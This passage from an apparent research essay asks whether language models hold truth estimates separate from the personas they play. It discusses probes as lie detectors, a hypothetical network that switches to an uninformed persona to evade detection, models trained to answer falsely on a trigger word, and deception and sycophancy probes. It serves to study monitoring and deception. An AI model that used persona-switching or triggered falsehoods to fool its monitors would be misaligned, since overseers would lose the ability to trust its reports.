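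Sturgeon and colleagues hypothesize that the result is shallow because the network already contains Darwin as a role it can adopt. In their account, a prompt or light fine-tuning retrieves the role and leaves the stored facts alone, whereas emergent misalignment changes the underlying facts and values. Berczi, whose team devised the method of using biographical examples, similarly describes the result as largely role-play, because the models work out that the user wants them to adopt a character. This explanation fits the data for examples and prompts, but it doesn't explain why a replayed conversation, which also only retrieves a role and changes no weights, can move the truth reading further than any of the training methods did.

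## Whether the network has a belief apart from the characters it plays

The idea that playing a role doesn't change the network's stored facts assumes that some claims count as true for the network whichever character it plays. Without an estimate of truth that stays the same across characters, the credence reading and the speaker reading would be the same, because the network's credence would just be the belief of whichever character was speaking. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such an estimate exists, partly because they disagree about what counts as a belief.

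### Role-play without a player

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that the network has no beliefs or goals of its own, even when combined with the procedure that samples its words. They call this combination the simulator and distinguish it from the characters it produces, which can appear to have beliefs if the network plays them convincingly. In their view, a chatbot is always playing a character.

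Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. When someone asks who the champions are, it answers France, who won in 2018. They describe the model as playing a knowledgeable, honest character from 2018 who believes that France are the champions, whereas a person who gave this answer would be making an honest mistake.

They also use the game of 20 questions as an example. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a language model makes each answer fit the earlier ones without choosing an object. If the player gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time. In the same way, the network maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far.

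This makes middling probe scores harder to interpret. Suppose a text could come from a doctor who is 90% sure of a claim or from a quack who gives it a 10% chance, and the network gives the doctor a 60% probability of being the speaker. The speaker's expected confidence is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A probe that tracked the speaker's confidence would seem to show doubt about the claim, when most of the doubt is about who is speaking.

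Shanahan and colleagues still allow most of what the credence reading needs. They describe an honest mistake as one in which the model plays a truthful character but has incorrect information in its weights. Such a mistake stays much the same when the answer is regenerated, whereas an invented answer varies. So something in the weights favours France, and would do so for any honest character the network played, unless the conversation mentioned Argentina's win. They don't call this a belief, but the credence reading needs only an estimate of what is true. They also limited their claims to base models, which are trained only to predict text, and said further training might blur the line between simulator and character.

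### The assistant as a selected character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic apply a similar picture to finished chatbots. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Users mostly interact with this assistant. The researchers think it makes sense to discuss the assistant's beliefs, as one would for a character in a novel, but are wary of attributing beliefs to the network that simulates it.

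They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. On the operating-system view, the network runs the characters neutrally, and only the characters have goals. On the router view, a simple mechanism picks which character to play and may serve a goal that none of the characters has.

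These views disagree about whether the network has goals, not about whether it has factual knowledge. Marks and colleagues list factual knowledge among the things a network needs to predict text well, so a network with no goals could still have an estimate of what is true that all its characters use. They rely on a similar idea to explain mistakes. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may have believed the claim too. When a chatbot miscounts the Rs in "strawberry", they suggest that the network itself doesn't know the number. If a network can lack knowledge in this sense, it can also have knowledge that its character lacks.

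Their appendix gives a case where the difference would matter for lie detection. Suppose a network can play one character whose knowledge runs to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make the informed character lie, or to switch to the uninformed character whenever the subject comes up, in which case no character is lying. The table shows how a probe should then classify a true statement about those Olympics.

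| What the network learned | Probe follows the network's estimate | Probe follows the current character's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The informed character lies | True | True |
| The uninformed character takes over | True | No clear verdict |

A lie detector that followed the current character would miss the switch, even though the network still had the information.

### Playing a role and realising it

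In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the systems people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense when we interpret it as believing something, whether or not it really does. We can then distinguish playing a role from realising it. An actor playing a flat-earther only plays the role, because she goes back to her own beliefs after the show. If a character's quasi-beliefs guide everything a system does in a conversation, and the system has no other beliefs to go back to, it arguably realises the character.

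Chalmers also argues that the entity with the quasi-beliefs is a virtual one tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) discusses users who become convinced that their chatbot has turned into a being called Aura, with its own beliefs and projects. On Chalmers's account, two conversations with the same network could involve entities with opposite quasi-beliefs. Gemma's reversal on chakras fits this account, since it happened in one conversation and left the weights unchanged. On this view, "the model's belief" is a misleading phrase because it suggests one belief for each set of weights.

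Quasi-beliefs can help predict behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity that any single output reflects only noisily. It tests this on kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and forecasts of social-science experiments, and concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models in such settings. But the predictions would work equally well whether the belief belonged to the network or to the assistant it plays.

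*Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three positions. Realists hold that the model has the character's mental states, simulationists that it simulates the character, and fictionalists that the character is a fiction the model generates. The paper defends fictionalism about the assistant. A probe can't show which position is right, because all three allow the activations to contain information about what the character believes. But it could help to show whether the activations also contain an estimate of a statement's truth that stays the same when the character changes.

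### The argument that probes read the assistant's belief

The persona selection model suggests an argument against treating a probe's output as the network's belief:

- The assistant is a character that the network plays.
- Researchers fit probes either to text in the assistant's voice or to plain statements on which the assistant would agree with the labels.
- When the network processes such text, it represents what the relevant character believes.
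- A probe fitted to this text may therefore follow the assistant's belief.

The conclusion is only that the probe "may" track the assistant's beliefs, because those beliefs match the facts in ordinary training data. This doesn't rule out that the network also has its own estimate of what is true, separate from its characters' beliefs, which a probe could find.

There is good evidence that the assistant is a character. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a direction separating the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the models' base versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations can move a chatbot away from the assistant's end of this direction, which may be related to Gemma's drift in long conversations. Marks and colleagues caution that features a model keeps from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret,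 which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

It is less clear how much the assistant character affects the way the network processes plain statements. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued them as part of a code notebook file instead of writing a poem. So the network doesn't normally take on the assistant character when it reads plain text, and it may instead represent the likely author of a bare statement.

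But the assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own replies. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin flip decides the assistant's task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it gave higher probability to the outcome the assistant would prefer, whereas its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. If beliefs spread in the same way, the assistant could influence a probe fitted to plain text in a chat model. The evidence is only suggestive because the experiment measured preferences rather than beliefs and the message was in chat format.

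### How models connect a statement to its speaker

The argument also assumes that the network links a statement to someone's belief. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Assertion and Belief*, using prompts based on a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet it is absurd to assert, because asserting something presents it as your belief.

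The researchers tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and several open models, on 200 such sentences by an imaginary speaker named Robin. Most models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions, as people do. In another version, Robin reads the first half aloud from a worksheet, so she isn't claiming that it's true. This raised acceptance by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 when the models reasoned before answering, while acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 15 and 6 points, respectively. So most of the models distinguish asserting a sentence from merely saying it.

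Zheng and colleagues then asked what Robin would say in 12 situations. In one, she has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it. Whether she would call it safe depends on whether she asserts only what she believes or only what her evidence supports.

| What Robin might say | If she asserts only what she believes | If she asserts only what her evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
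| "The skywalk is safe" | No | Yes |
| "The skywalk is not safe" | Yes | No |
| "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" | No | Yes |

The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models mostly expected Robin to say what she believes, even when her evidence pointed the other way. When the K2 models reasoned first, both rules fit their answers about equally well. This supports the assumption that a plain assertion gives a model information about the speaker's belief.

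The models were much less consistent in the other direction, when they had to infer Robin's situation from one of Moore's sentences. With reasoning turned on, they accepted 27% to 58% of the situations in which their own ratings implied that Robin would not say the sentence, depending on the model family. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and didn't work out the answer from the speaker's beliefs. This weakens the idea that a network infers a speaker's belief from every statement it reads. The study used no probes, though, and Robin's beliefs are not the assistant's, so it doesn't show what a truth direction represents.

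### Whether character directions make better probes

If probes detect properties of a character, restricting them to directions that distinguish characters should help them work on new data. Mahadik and Skapars also built axes for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) from characters such as a flatterer and a people-pleaser, and opposites such as a sceptic and a blunt adviser. An axis built from the sycophancy and deception characters together helped probes transfer between the two behaviours.

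The improvement was largest where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. Transfer got worse between some pairs of datasets where it had already worked well, and some test sets had as few as 22 examples. The improvement supports the premise that the network represents the relevant character, but these probes, like the deception probes, predicted how a character behaves, not whether a statement is true.

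### Networks without an assistant, and characters who deny the facts

One reply to the argument is that truth directions also appear in networks that never had assistant training, such as Pythia, a base model, and the toy network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on pairs of facts with no named speakers. Bortoletto and colleagues found consistent patterns in how base and fine-tuned models represent beliefs in stories. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of a chat model's features were specific to it, which suggests that it inherits most of its features from its base model, perhaps including the truth direction. But features new in chat models often concern refusals or responses to false information, so assistant training may change how a network handles falsehoods.

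This reply shows that a truth direction can exist without an assistant. The direction could still represent a speaker's belief, because a base model predicts what some author would write, and the author of a textbook-like sentence is probably knowledgeable and careful, as the assistant is.

Another reply is that facts can still be read from the network's activations when the character it is playing denies them. Von Klinski and colleagues showed this with zealot characters, and Mallen and colleagues showed it with models trained to answer wrongly when the prompt mentions Bob.

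A defender of the speaker reading can say that the recovered facts are the beliefs of a background character, such as the default assistant or the narrator. That is possible, but it gives up the original claim that the direction represents the beliefs of whoever is speaking. If the background character is never replaced and always agrees with what the network learned, its beliefs are hard to distinguish from the network's estimates. They would differ only if the character made mistakes that the network didn't, like the uninformed character in the Olympics example.

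*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, which scored probes on accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity, leaves the same question open. Its most encouraging results came from single attention heads. It concludes that language models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which counts a state as a belief because of the role it plays. But a probe that read the assistant's belief or expert opinion could also satisfy all four criteria. The uniformity criterion requires one decoding method to work across subjects, but doesn't require it to work across characters.

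### One set of facts or one for each character

Simple arithmetic shows what a belief apart from the characters would require. Let e(c, x) be how strongly character c endorses claim x, and split it into two parts:

e(c, x) = k(x) + d(c, x)

Here k is the same for every character, and d is how far a given character departs from it. Suppose an astronomer and the assistant endorse "The Earth is round" at +5 and a flat-earther rejects it at −4. One can always define k as the average, which is +2 here, but none of the three characters endorses the sentence at that level. Alternatively, the network could store +5 as its estimate and −9 as the flat-earther's departure from it. Both descriptions give the same three numbers, so the characters' answers alone can't show whether the network has an estimate of its own. That depends on whether the network computes k separately and uses it to work out what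 each character would say.

A network that plays many characters can save storage by keeping one common estimate of the facts. Suppose it plays 1,000 characters and knows a million facts. Storing each character's view of each fact would take a billion entries. If each character disagrees with the common estimate on only 1,000 facts, the network can store the estimate in a million entries and the exceptions in another million. Real networks don't store facts as lists, but training should still favour a shared representation of whatever most characters agree on.

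Steele and colleagues found a similar arrangement for facts stated in the prompt, with a shared slot and a separate viewpoint component. It is not yet known whether networks handle facts learned in training the same way. A shared set of facts might also reflect what most people say, including their errors, so finding one would not show whether it is the network's own estimate or a learned model of common opinion.
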